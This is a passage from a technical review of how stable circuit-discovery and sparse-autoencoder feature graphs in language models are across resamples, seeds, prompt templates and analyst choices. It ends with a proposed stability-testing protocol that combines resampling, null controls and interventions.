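|---|---|---|---|
| whole graph | all | one-to-one | 0.22 |
| whole graph | all | sparse combinations | 0.57 |
| selected features only | all | sparse combinations | 0.85 |
| selected features only | selected only | sparse combinations | 0.47 |

The rise from 0.22 to 0.57 shows that much of the apparent disagreement comes from allowing each feature only one partner. Only 20% of the decoder vectors had a good enough fit with just one vector from the other seed.

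The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from the selection cutoff. Suppose a selected feature in one SAE corresponds to a mixture of two features in the other, ranked 20th and 35th. The second SAE selects only the top 32, so its graph leaves out the feature ranked 35th and all its edges. Adding back the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, which brings the score to about 0.75. Adding back a random tenth recovered only 11%. However, a tenth of the unselected features is about 1,600, or 50 times the number selected, so many of the features in the closest tenth still rank far below the cutoff.

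A similar loss (0.34 instead of 0.38) occurred between two runs that started from the same weights but saw the training data in a different order. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't solve the problem if anything else about the training changes.

### Separating changes in nodes from changes in edges

All these comparisons between seeds use the same network, so a difference between the graphs can't mean that the network uses a different mechanism. Some edges disappear because their features are numbered differently, others because a feature has split or fallen just below the cutoff. These causes don't explain all the differences in Li's results, where even sparse combinations left 43% of the whole graph unexplained.

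A single overlap score for edges hides these differences. Suppose that two graphs each have 64 features and 226 edges, like one of Meherab and colleagues' graphs, and that half of the features have a match. If the edges are spread evenly, only about 56 edges in each graph connect two matched features. If all 56 reappear, the Jaccard index is 1 among the matched features but only 0.14 for the whole graphs. Anyone who reports only the 0.14 would wrongly conclude that the edges are unstable. Studies therefore need to report how many features match and, separately, how many edges between matched features reappear.

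Edges can also be unstable when the features stay the same. With one fixed SAE, the features are identical in every resample, but an algorithm such as PC may still draw a borderline edge in only half of them. Circuits made of attention heads or whole layers also have fixed nodes, so any instability in them must come from the edges or from the choice of components.

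## Does intervening on the network remove the instability?

The most serious objection to learning graphs from recorded activations is that researchers can intervene on the network instead. In the earlier network with U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, a single intervention showed that U doesn't affect W.

### The case for learning from observations

The usual objection to interventions, that they take too much compute, is weak by itself. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP layers and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) estimates that measuring every edge exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. But gradients can approximate the effect of every edge on the output with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, and recording the activations already takes one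 forward pass. Avoiding interventions saves more compute for effects between features, since each target feature needs its own backward pass.

Interactions between features are a better argument for using recordings. Suppose that features A and B are both active and that either one is enough to activate Z. Setting only one of them to zero leaves Z active, so testing one feature at a time misses both links. With 64 features, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples to test. Recordings cover many combinations at once, because on some prompts only A is active and on others neither is, but they cover only the combinations that occur naturally.

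Interventions can also create activations that the network never produces on its own. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found shifts away from the natural distribution with three popular methods, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions.

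Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate, because the output can then change as the researcher predicted but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues built small examples of both cases.

These are good reasons to use recordings to choose which links to test, but a causal claim still needs an intervention. Ideally, the graphs from interventions would at least be stable.

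### Gradients as a substitute for patching

A patching score needs an original prompt and a corrupted one. The original might be "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna", and the corrupted prompt might have other names. The network runs on the original prompt, except that one edge carries the value it has on the corrupted prompt:

score = Y(original prompt, with the edge's corrupted value) − Y(original prompt)

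Y measures the output, for example how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom".

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate run for each edge. It scores an edge by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient of Y, which is the rate at which Y changes with that value. The result is exact only if Y changes linearly with the edge's value. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, uses the average gradient over several inputs on the line between the vectors that represent the corrupted prompt and those that represent the original. Both methods average an edge's scores over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages.

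A toy example shows how the approximations can go wrong. Let the input x move from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (original), and let two edges carry a = x² and b = x. The output is Y = a² + 0.8b.

| Method | Size of the score for a | Size of the score for b | Higher-ranked edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.8 | a |
| EAP, gradient at the original input | 2 | 0.8 | a |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted input | 0 | 0.8 | b |
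| EAP-IG | 0.67 | 0.8 | b |

If the circuit has room for only one edge, EAP-IG picks the wrong one. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

### Resampling the prompts changes the circuit

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. The network is deterministic, so this variation comes from the edge mattering more on some prompts than on others, not from measurement error. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

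Averaging scores over many prompts makes them much more stable. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. For EAP, the standard error would be 10% or more. Edges that score far above the cutoff stay in the circuit either way, but those near it can enter or leave when the prompts change.

They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the name task above, subject–verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. The overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

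| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all combinations of model and task | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Overlap, the five combinations tested in all three ways | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B on names: share of outputs where the circuit differs from the full model | 66% | 15% | 16% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement met this threshold. Its overlap was 1.00, but its circuit had only one edge.

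The 0.8 threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. With the default settings, the circuit for names in Llama-3.2-1B had seven edges. Replacing one of seven edges lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing one of 100 lowers it to 0.98. The bootstrap overlap for this circuit was 0.39, roughly equivalent to replacing three of its seven edges.

Some circuits are stable across sets of prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that process whether something is animate. It repeated the search on three sets of prompts in each of four models and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. Three sets are far fewer than 100, but the result suggests that instability depends on the task and the method.

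### Why did the bootstrap do worse than new data?

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. The bootstrap's smaller effective sample size probably explains little of the gap, although this is an inference that Méloux and colleagues did not test.

EAP-IG ranks edges by their average scores and, unlike PC's test, doesn't use the number of prompts. If an edge's score has variance σ² across prompts, the difference between its averages in two bootstrap samples of n prompts has a variance of about 2σ²/n, and for two new datasets of n prompts the variance is also 2σ²/n. Two bootstrap circuits should therefore overlap about as much as two circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap averages are further from the true average, but comparing bootstrap circuits with each other doesn't measure that distance.

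The gap could arise if the new datasets were larger than the original. The last row of the table also suggests that the experiments differed in other ways besides the resampling. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different output from the full model four times as often as the circuits from new datasets. Losing half the information in a sample would hardly have such a large effect. So the value of 0.561 is good evidence that these circuits are unstable, but comparing it with 0.790 doesn't show that new data give more stable circuits than resampled data.

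A low overlap can have several causes, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Do more prompts help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | yes | keeping only edges that appear in most resamples |
| Error in approximate scores | only with random error | exact patching or a better approximation |
| Several mechanisms averaged together | the average becomes stable but may describe none of them | a separate circuit for each kind of prompt |
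| The analyst's choices | no | repeating the search with other reasonable settings |
| Non-identifiability: several circuits fit equally well | no | comparing what the circuits compute |

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with sampling noise by turning edge frequencies into a guarantee. Their method works with any algorithm that finds circuits:

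1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

Both decisions require enough runs to be statistically secure. With 99.9% confidence, they then stay the same after up to r edits to the dataset, each adding, removing or replacing one prompt.

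The guarantee holds because a subsample that contains none of the edited prompts is the same before and after the edits. The chance of drawing such a subsample is pʳ, so the edits can change an edge's frequency by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6, one edit can lower a frequency of 95% to 55% at worst, so the edge still appears in most runs. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit. These settings are for image networks, where the components are neurons instead of edges.

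Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after such edits, but their proof covers only the majority vote. An edge that falls from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain if rerun on the edited data. The proof therefore guarantees that a certified edge won't become a minority choice, but a second run could still return a different circuit.

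For GPT-2 small, the guarantees covered between 8 and 59 edits to datasets of 100 prompts. The larger guarantees require deleting 99% of the prompts for each subsample, which leaves one prompt on average. About 37% of subsamples contain no prompts, so whether an edge passes a 90% threshold depends on how the program treats an empty dataset.

Resampling can add little computation. For an image network, 1,000 subsamples took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run, because the program scored each image once and recalculated only the averages for each subsample. Without this shortcut, the subsamples took 1,007 seconds. A search that removes edges one at a time couldn't reuse its scores this way, since each score depends on which edges it has already removed.

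Certified circuits in GPT-2 small also needed 38% to 75% fewer edges to match the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks. Many of the edges that EAP-IG included were apparently unnecessary. But an edge that EAP-IG scores too highly on every prompt would easily pass certification, just as an edge created by a missing common cause passes the bootstrap.

### A better score, and circuits that differ by template

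Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a more accurate approximation called CEAP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole path from the corrupted input to the original and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's value. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value during that step, and adds up the results:

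score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (edge value at step k + 1 − edge value at step k)

In the toy example, this gives 1 for a and 0.8 for b, the same as exact patching. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches in the order of their patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. Real networks are more complicated because one branch can affect another.

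The stability test used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, across four models and three tasks. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and they were similarly faithful to the full model. So some of EAP-IG's instability comes from its approximation.

Exact patching doesn't remove the remaining instability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC, which searches edge by edge and patches each one directly, in five Pythia models. When it repeated the search on new prompts of the same kind, the average overlap was between 0.39 and 0.80, and was lowest in the largest model.

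Wu and colleagues also found that the circuit depends on the prompt's template (a fixed sentence pattern with changing words), a problem that no scoring method can fix. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They found a similar dependence in Pythia-160M and on the other tasks.

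Noise alone can't explain this, because it would also have made circuits within a group differ. A single circuit for the whole task would then be an average of two mechanisms. Suppose a set of edges has an effect of 1 on one group of templates and 0 on the other. If each group supplies half of 100 prompts, the average effect is 0.5, and it typically varies between 0.45 and 0.55 across bootstrap samples. With a cutoff of 0.5, the edges enter or leave the circuit together, depending on which group has more prompts in the sample.

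This would also produce the separate clusters of overlap values that Méloux and colleagues sometimes saw in GPT-2 small, although they point out that a few borderline edges could too.

The near-zero overlap between templates seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averaged circuits can overlap even when the circuits for individual templates don't. The paraphrases may also have changed the prompts less than the templates did.

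Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes further than the evidence from three simple tasks and two small models, especially since the agreement templates formed only two groups. But researchers should still check whether their prompts share a circuit before averaging over them. In one case, patching in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs instead.

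They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may reuse the same few components for everything.

### How much depends on the analyst?

Some choices about how to intervene barely change the result. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023), an early study of image classifiers, weakened connections by different amounts in 1,000 runs, and 98% to 100% of the important nodes reappeared every time. But the study varied only the strength of the intervention, not the images, and it counted nodes instead of edges.

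The choice of pruning thresholds also changes the graph a great deal. Attribution graphs for a single prompt are too large to read, so researchers prune them to the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs with nine combinations of thresholds, and the average overlap between the results was 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt, model and feature dictionary stayed the same, so these differences come on top of those Li found between SAE seeds. Parekh deliberately chose settings where no result would contain another, so more similar thresholds would have given higher overlaps.

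Parekh keeps only the edges that survive every setting. This borrows the idea of stability selection, but Parekh acknowledges that it lacks the bound on false edges because the settings aren't random samples. Parekh then copied in the surviving features' activations from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in any of the pruned graphs. The surviving features therefore affect the output, but this experiment doesn't test the individual edges between them.

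The largest study of analysts' choices is Mahale (2026), *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe a model the same way in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The study tested GPT-2 small on the name task and varied seven choices: the discovery method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

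Most of this low overlap comes from differences in size, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Even if a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. Mahale's counts of circuits by size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 4%. The median would therefore be close to 4% even if the smaller circuit were always part of the larger one. Analysts did get very different circuits, but the median is weak evidence about whether they would disagree on the most important edges.

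Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement by a fixed rule, such as "early layers, many components". The statements differed in 73% of pairs of circuits. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other attributed the same behaviour to late layers. In a fairer comparison, where the statements named only the layers and both circuits were the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the computation happens, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

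Fixing the seed lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the evaluation measure lowered it to 59.4%. This is compatible with the large effect of resampling that Méloux and colleagues found, because exchanging a few edges rarely changes which layers dominate a circuit. Statements about the dominant layers are therefore much less sensitive to resampling than the edges themselves. Fixing one choice also leaves the other six free to vary. The result shows that the choice of prompts isn't the main source of disagreement between analysts, but it doesn't show that the same edges would reappear if only the prompts changed.

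Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once and got 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the year task. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, but only 94 edges appeared in at least 30%. Almost all possible edges were therefore excluded every time, but which of the remaining few hundred were included varied from circuit to circuit.

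### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Even with unlimited prompts, exact patching and fixed settings, there may not be one right circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every possible circuit. They found several different circuits that reproduced the behaviour of the same network. No amount of data of the same kind would be enough to choose between them, just as observations alone aren't enough to choose between the graphs in an equivalence class.

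One reply is that this instability doesn't matter if the circuits do the same thing. A network can have redundant paths, and a search for a small circuit has to drop some of them. If small differences in the data determine which paths it drops, the edges change but the explanation stays the same.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the best evidence for this reply. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The experiment varied how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed condition, and repeated each search three times, for 75 circuits in total. Circuits from different bands looked different, and those for rare words were usually larger. Further tests suggested that the differences had little to do with word frequency:

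- A circuit from one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.
- Edges found in only one condition helped almost as much in the others. When added to the edges common to all five, they raised accuracy elsewhere by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition.
- In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges common to all five had lacked.

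The first result is weaker than it looks, because two different methods of copying could both work on new prompts. The third is more convincing, since it suggests that the circuits consist of a shared part plus optional parts. To check its tests, the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule, and those tests detected the difference in all six.

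Mahale argues that the reply fails for the name task, because different circuits get different prompts right. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong in 60% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none and 1 is perfect), was only 0.015. However, the smallest circuits averaged about 51% accuracy, and guessing between two names gives 50%, so these circuits aren't alternative explanations of how the model does the task.

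Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. This is harder to dismiss, but kappa here mostly reflects the few prompts that the circuits get wrong. Two circuits with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of prompts and have a kappa of zero. They could share a mechanism for the easy prompts and fail on different hard ones because each lacks different extra edges. A direct test would be to keep only the edges they share and measure how much of the accuracy remains, as in the copying task.

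Equal performance is also poor evidence when the performance is bad. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on the name task in the instruction-trained Llama model. Six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 69% to 72% of prompts, so these circuits fit about equally well mainly because they all fit badly. They had 3 to 12 edges, and some barely overlapped.

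The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this instability. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component, including connections the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Two circuits can then appear equally good because the evaluation adds back their missing edges.

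The copying result covers connections between attention heads and MLP layers but not features inside those components, so we can't tell from it whether differences between feature graphs are equally harmless.

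## How should an edge-stability test on activations be run?

A test of a feature graph needs both resampling and interventions, plus controls that show what chance alone would produce. Resampling is needed because circuits can change with the prompts even when every edge comes from an intervention. Interventions are needed because a feature graph can stay the same across every resample without containing any causal links. Published studies have tried parts of every step below, but apparently none has run the whole sequence on a learned feature graph.

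| Step | What it guards against | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the thresholds | choosing the criterion that flatters the result | circuits, SAE features |
| 2. Resample whole prompts | treating similar tokens as independent | circuits |
| 3. Rerun everything, then retrain the SAE | instability in earlier stages of the analysis | circuits, attribution graphs |
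| 4. Compare with nulls | edges that chance or an untrained network would also give | SAE features, one feature graph without arrows |
| 5. Change the generator | edges that depend on units, wording or settings | circuits, simulated data |
| 6. Test on networks with known mechanisms | edges that are stable but wrong | circuit searches, one regression method, but not edge frequencies |
| 7. Intervene on stable, unstable and absent edges | reading a dependence as a causal link | single features and groups of features |

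### Fix the claim before looking at the edges

Claims about the skeleton, edge direction and effect size need different counts. For the skeleton, an edge counts as present whichever way it points. This is also the fairest way to compare algorithms, because some return a single graph and others an equivalence class. For this reason, *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice* (2023) converts all graphs to skeletons before counting false and missing edges.

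To measure how stable an edge's direction is, the test should count X → Y and Y → X separately. If the features come from different layers and the analyst supplies the layer order, every arrow will point the same way in every resample, but this isn't evidence because the supplied order already fixed the direction. Features should come from several layers if the test is meant to support a causal claim, because features in the same layer can't affect each other.

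For effect size, it's better to record the estimated weight in each resample than whether the edge passed a cutoff. An edge near the cutoff appears in some resamples and not others even if its weight barely changes.

The analyst should also write down the minimum effect size, the frequency that counts as stable, and the type of intervention. Mahale committed the analysis plan before the main runs and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible result. Plans can still change for good reasons. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied SAE features in a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. They found one of their planned tests too lenient, so they replaced it, checked the replacement on control data before looking at the real results, and logged the change.

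### Resample prompts, not tokens

Tokens from one prompt share a topic and a style, so another token from the same prompt usually adds less information than a token from a new one. Suppose each prompt has m tokens, and the quantity we average has a correlation of ρ between tokens of the same prompt. The variance of the average is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent rows. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 300 prompts of 100 tokens and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 30,000 rows therefore contain about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

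For an edge, we average the product of the two standardised features. If the features are unrelated, the ρ of this product is their separate within-prompt correlations multiplied together, so a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 for each feature.

A design effect of 10.9 isn't extreme. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar one for language models on a reading-comprehension benchmark that has several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which gives a design effect of 9.3.

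Ignoring the design effect makes false edges look very stable. With ρ = 0.1, a single 5% test that treats the tokens as independent keeps an absent edge 55% of the time. The table shows what happens under resampling if none of the 2,016 pairs of 64 features has an edge:

| What we resample | Sample size used in PC's test | Chance that an absent edge has a frequency above 90% | Expected number of such edges |
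|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (bootstrap) | 30,000 | 33% | about 660 |
| Prompts (bootstrap) | 30,000 | 7% | about 135 |
| Half of the prompts at a time | 1,376 (effective size) | 0.005% | 0.1 |

In the middle row, resampling whole prompts gives the right amount of variation between resamples, but PC's formula still uses n = 30,000, so PC keeps far too many edges in each resample. The analyst has to give PC the effective sample size or reduce each prompt to one row of data. Averaging each feature over a prompt's tokens gives one row per prompt, but it hides relationships between features at different positions.

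The unit to resample is the largest group of correlated rows, which may be larger than a prompt. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 10 templates, and the correlation between prompts from the same template is also 0.1. The design effect for prompts is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, leaving the equivalent of 77 independent prompts. We should then resample templates, but 10 is too few for reliable edge frequencies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including those adjusted for groups, can fail when there are few data points. Adding templates would help more than adding prompts per template.

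Half-subsamples are the simplest choice here among the resampling schemes that Banerjee and colleagues tested, because they contain no repeated prompts to correct for. With 100 resamples, an edge frequency of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

### Rerun everything, first with the SAE fixed

Each resample should go through every step that used the data, including the choice of features. If the original analysis kept the 64 most active features, a resample may keep a slightly different 64, and an edge can disappear because one of its endpoints wasn't selected. It helps to run the test both with the original 64 features held fixed and with the selection repeated, because the difference shows how much of the instability comes from selecting features. Méloux and colleagues reran their full circuit search on every bootstrap sample, but feature selection didn't add instability there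 because their nodes were fixed parts of the network.

The analyst should first resample with the SAE held fixed. The analyst can then train several more SAEs with new seeds and a new order of training data, match their features to the originals, and repeat the resampling with each. The report should give the share of features that have a match separately from the share of edges that reappear between matched features, as in the comparisons between SAE seeds. Five SAEs give ten pairs to compare, which is enough to tell whether most edges depend on the SAE but not to estimate a frequency for each edge.

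### Nulls that are hard to beat

Shuffling each feature separately, as in the earlier checks on gene data and SAE features, shows how many edges chance alone produces. When the rows are tokens, we should move each feature's values in blocks of one whole prompt. Shuffling single tokens would also remove the similarity within prompts, so the false edge rate in the shuffled data would be 5%, the test's nominal rate, even though it was 55% in the real data.

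A randomly initialised network with the same architecture and prompts can serve as a baseline, since it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common measures of SAE quality don't always separate trained networks from random ones. Edges in a random network can be real dependencies, for instance because two features respond to the same word, but they aren't evidence of anything that training produced. Because the random network needs its own SAE, we can compare how many stable edges the two networks have, but not the individual edges.

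Random graphs with the same number of edges show how much agreement to expect by chance. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives an example with five variables whose true graph has eight of the ten possible edges. Random graphs with seven edges had a median precision of 0.86, so guessing alone can produce high precision. For skeletons, the number of correct guesses follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn, so we can calculate the chance level exactly.

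*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) applies this control to a variant of DAGMA. For each simulated dataset, it compares the learned graph's error with that of a random DAG with exactly as many edges. The learned graphs had much lower errors. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) instead keeps the learned graph's shape, including any hubs, but shuffles the node names and checks how well each version fits the independencies in the data. In many settings, graphs from causal discovery algorithms and simulated experts did not fit significantly better than the shuffled versions.

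A null can also be too easy to beat. Neeraj and Sarkar first tested whether removing a feature changed the network's output more than removing a random direction did. They expected 5% of ordinary features to pass, but between 9% and 63% did, probably because most random directions miss the part of the activation space that the network uses. With this test, 58 features met all three of their criteria, but none did with stricter nulls and a correction for multiple tests. The criteria were an effect on the output, a link to a known physical quantity, and a match in an SAE with another seed.

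Their results also show why a stability test needs its own null. In the trained network, 1% to 9% of features reappeared with another seed, compared with up to 32% for SAEs trained on shuffled activations.

The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence for a single edge can be. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), or 0.002 for 499 shuffles. To certify one edge among 2,016 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, we would need a p-value of about 0.000025, which takes roughly 40,000 shuffles. Estimating the share of false edges at each frequency takes far fewer shuffles, but it doesn't certify any individual edge.

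### Change one part of the generator at a time

Some changes should leave the graph alone, while others may legitimately alter it:

- Rescaling the features should change nothing. Only methods that are sensitive to units, such as NOTEARS and DAGMA, need this check.
- New templates and text sources can change real dependencies. An edge that disappears isn't necessarily false, but any claim about it has to name the source.
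- Moving each set of features by one layer tests whether the result depends on exactly where we read the activations. The residual stream retains much of its content, so an edge between layers 3 and 9 should often reappear between layers 4 and 10, after we match the features.
- Different penalties show whether an edge depends on how sparse the analyst wants the graph to be.

A test that changes the source of the inputs needs a baseline, which is the overlap between graphs learned from two separate samples of the same source. Suppose two separate sets of 300 exam questions give graphs with an overlap of 0.50, while a set of exam questions and a set of news articles give graphs with an overlap of 0.45. The change of source then matters little, even though 0.45 looks low by itself. All the sets must be the same size.

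Settings can matter as much as the data. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed both how EAP-IG combined scores and what it used as replacement values. The resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the one from the original settings.

Changing a penalty usually changes the number of edges, which can distort comparisons. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, the statements derived from them disagreed more often than those from random circuits (73% of pairs compared with 68%). Among circuits of equal size, they disagreed less often than those from random circuits. We should therefore compare graphs with the same number of edges, or check whether the denser graph contains all the edges of the sparser one.

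### Calibrate on networks with a known mechanism

Edge frequencies are more useful if we know how often an edge with a frequency of, say, 90% is correct. To find out, we need networks whose mechanism we know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, so the code shows which parts of the network should affect which. But most weights and activations in these transformers are zero, and no two features overlap, so they differ from trained networks in the ways that make causal discovery difficult.

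Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a more realistic set of 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a given circuit. During training, they copied activations from one input to another in both the network and the circuit, and penalised the network when its output didn't change in the same way as the circuit's. They also swapped activations in parts of the network outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output, because the network could otherwise learn the right circuit and still use other parts.

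These models provide some encouraging evidence for learning graphs from recorded activations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* regressed later activations on earlier ones in 16 of the small transformers and in the one for the name task. Without interventions, it produced graphs about as accurate as those from EAP and EAP-IG. However, it took the edge directions from the layer order, and its nodes were parts of the network, not SAE features.

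For a stability test, we would run steps 2 to 4 on each of these transformers, group the edges by frequency, and calculate the share of correct edges in each group. Nobody appears to have published such a calibration. Each model performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs because the models have too few features. The known circuits may also be imperfect, since setting activations outside them to zero sometimes affected the output. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on larger ones, but success on them doesn't guarantee success on larger ones.

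### Intervene on stable, unstable and absent edges

The test should cover stable edges, unstable edges, and pairs of features with no edge between them. Testing only the stable edges would show how many are causal, but not whether they are more likely to be causal than the others. The pairs without an edge should resemble the stable ones in their layers and in how often their features are active, because a rarely active feature has few chances to affect anything. The prompts should be new, since an edge may appear in the graph because of quirks in the old ones.

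The intervention must also measure the kind of effect that an edge represents. In graphs learned by PC, GES and LiNGAM, an edge represents a direct effect, but changing one feature and measuring a later one gives the total effect along all paths. In the chain X → Y → Z, changing X changes Z, although the graph correctly has no edge between X and Z. In the earlier example of near-cancellation, X has a direct effect of −0.83 on Z but a total effect of only 0.17.

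The first half of a suitable procedure appears in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which sets one SAE feature to zero on 200 inputs and measures every later feature. We can extend it to direct effects:

1. Run the network on a new prompt where the source feature is active, and record all the features in the graph.
2. Change the source feature. Add only the resulting difference to the original activation, so that the part the SAE can't reconstruct stays in place.
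3. Run the network up to the next layer in the graph, and record how its features differ from the first run. These are the direct effects on that layer.
4. Set those features back to their original values and continue to the following layer. Repeat until the last one.

Leaving out step 4 gives the total effects. A "direct" effect here is one that doesn't pass through another feature in the graph, though it may pass through features outside the graph. Setting many features back at once can create activations that no prompt would produce, so the test is worth repeating with a value from another prompt in place of zero. Edges that pass only one version are best treated as unconfirmed.

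Ablating a whole group of features can show that the group affects the output, but it doesn't test the edges within the group. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) linked features whose activations rise and fall together, then ablated connected groups of them and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. Those predictions could change even if every edge inside a group were wrong.

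### What each combination of results permits

In the table, an edge is "stable" if it passed the frequency threshold and few or no edges in the shuffled data did. An edge is "confirmed" if its direct effect exceeded the minimum on new prompts.

| Resampling | Generator change | Intervention | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Confirmed | There is a causal link in this network, for the inputs and the kind of intervention tested. |
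| Stable | Stable | Not confirmed | The dependence is real and holds across sources. A common cause is a likely explanation. |
| Stable | Changes | Confirmed | There is a causal link, but recordings show it only for some sources or settings. |
| Stable | Changes | Not confirmed | The dependence belongs to one text source or, if rescaling changed it, the edge depends on the units. |
| Unstable | Either | Confirmed | There is a causal link. The evidence is the intervention, not the graph. |
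| Unstable | Either | Not confirmed | The data support no claim about this edge. |
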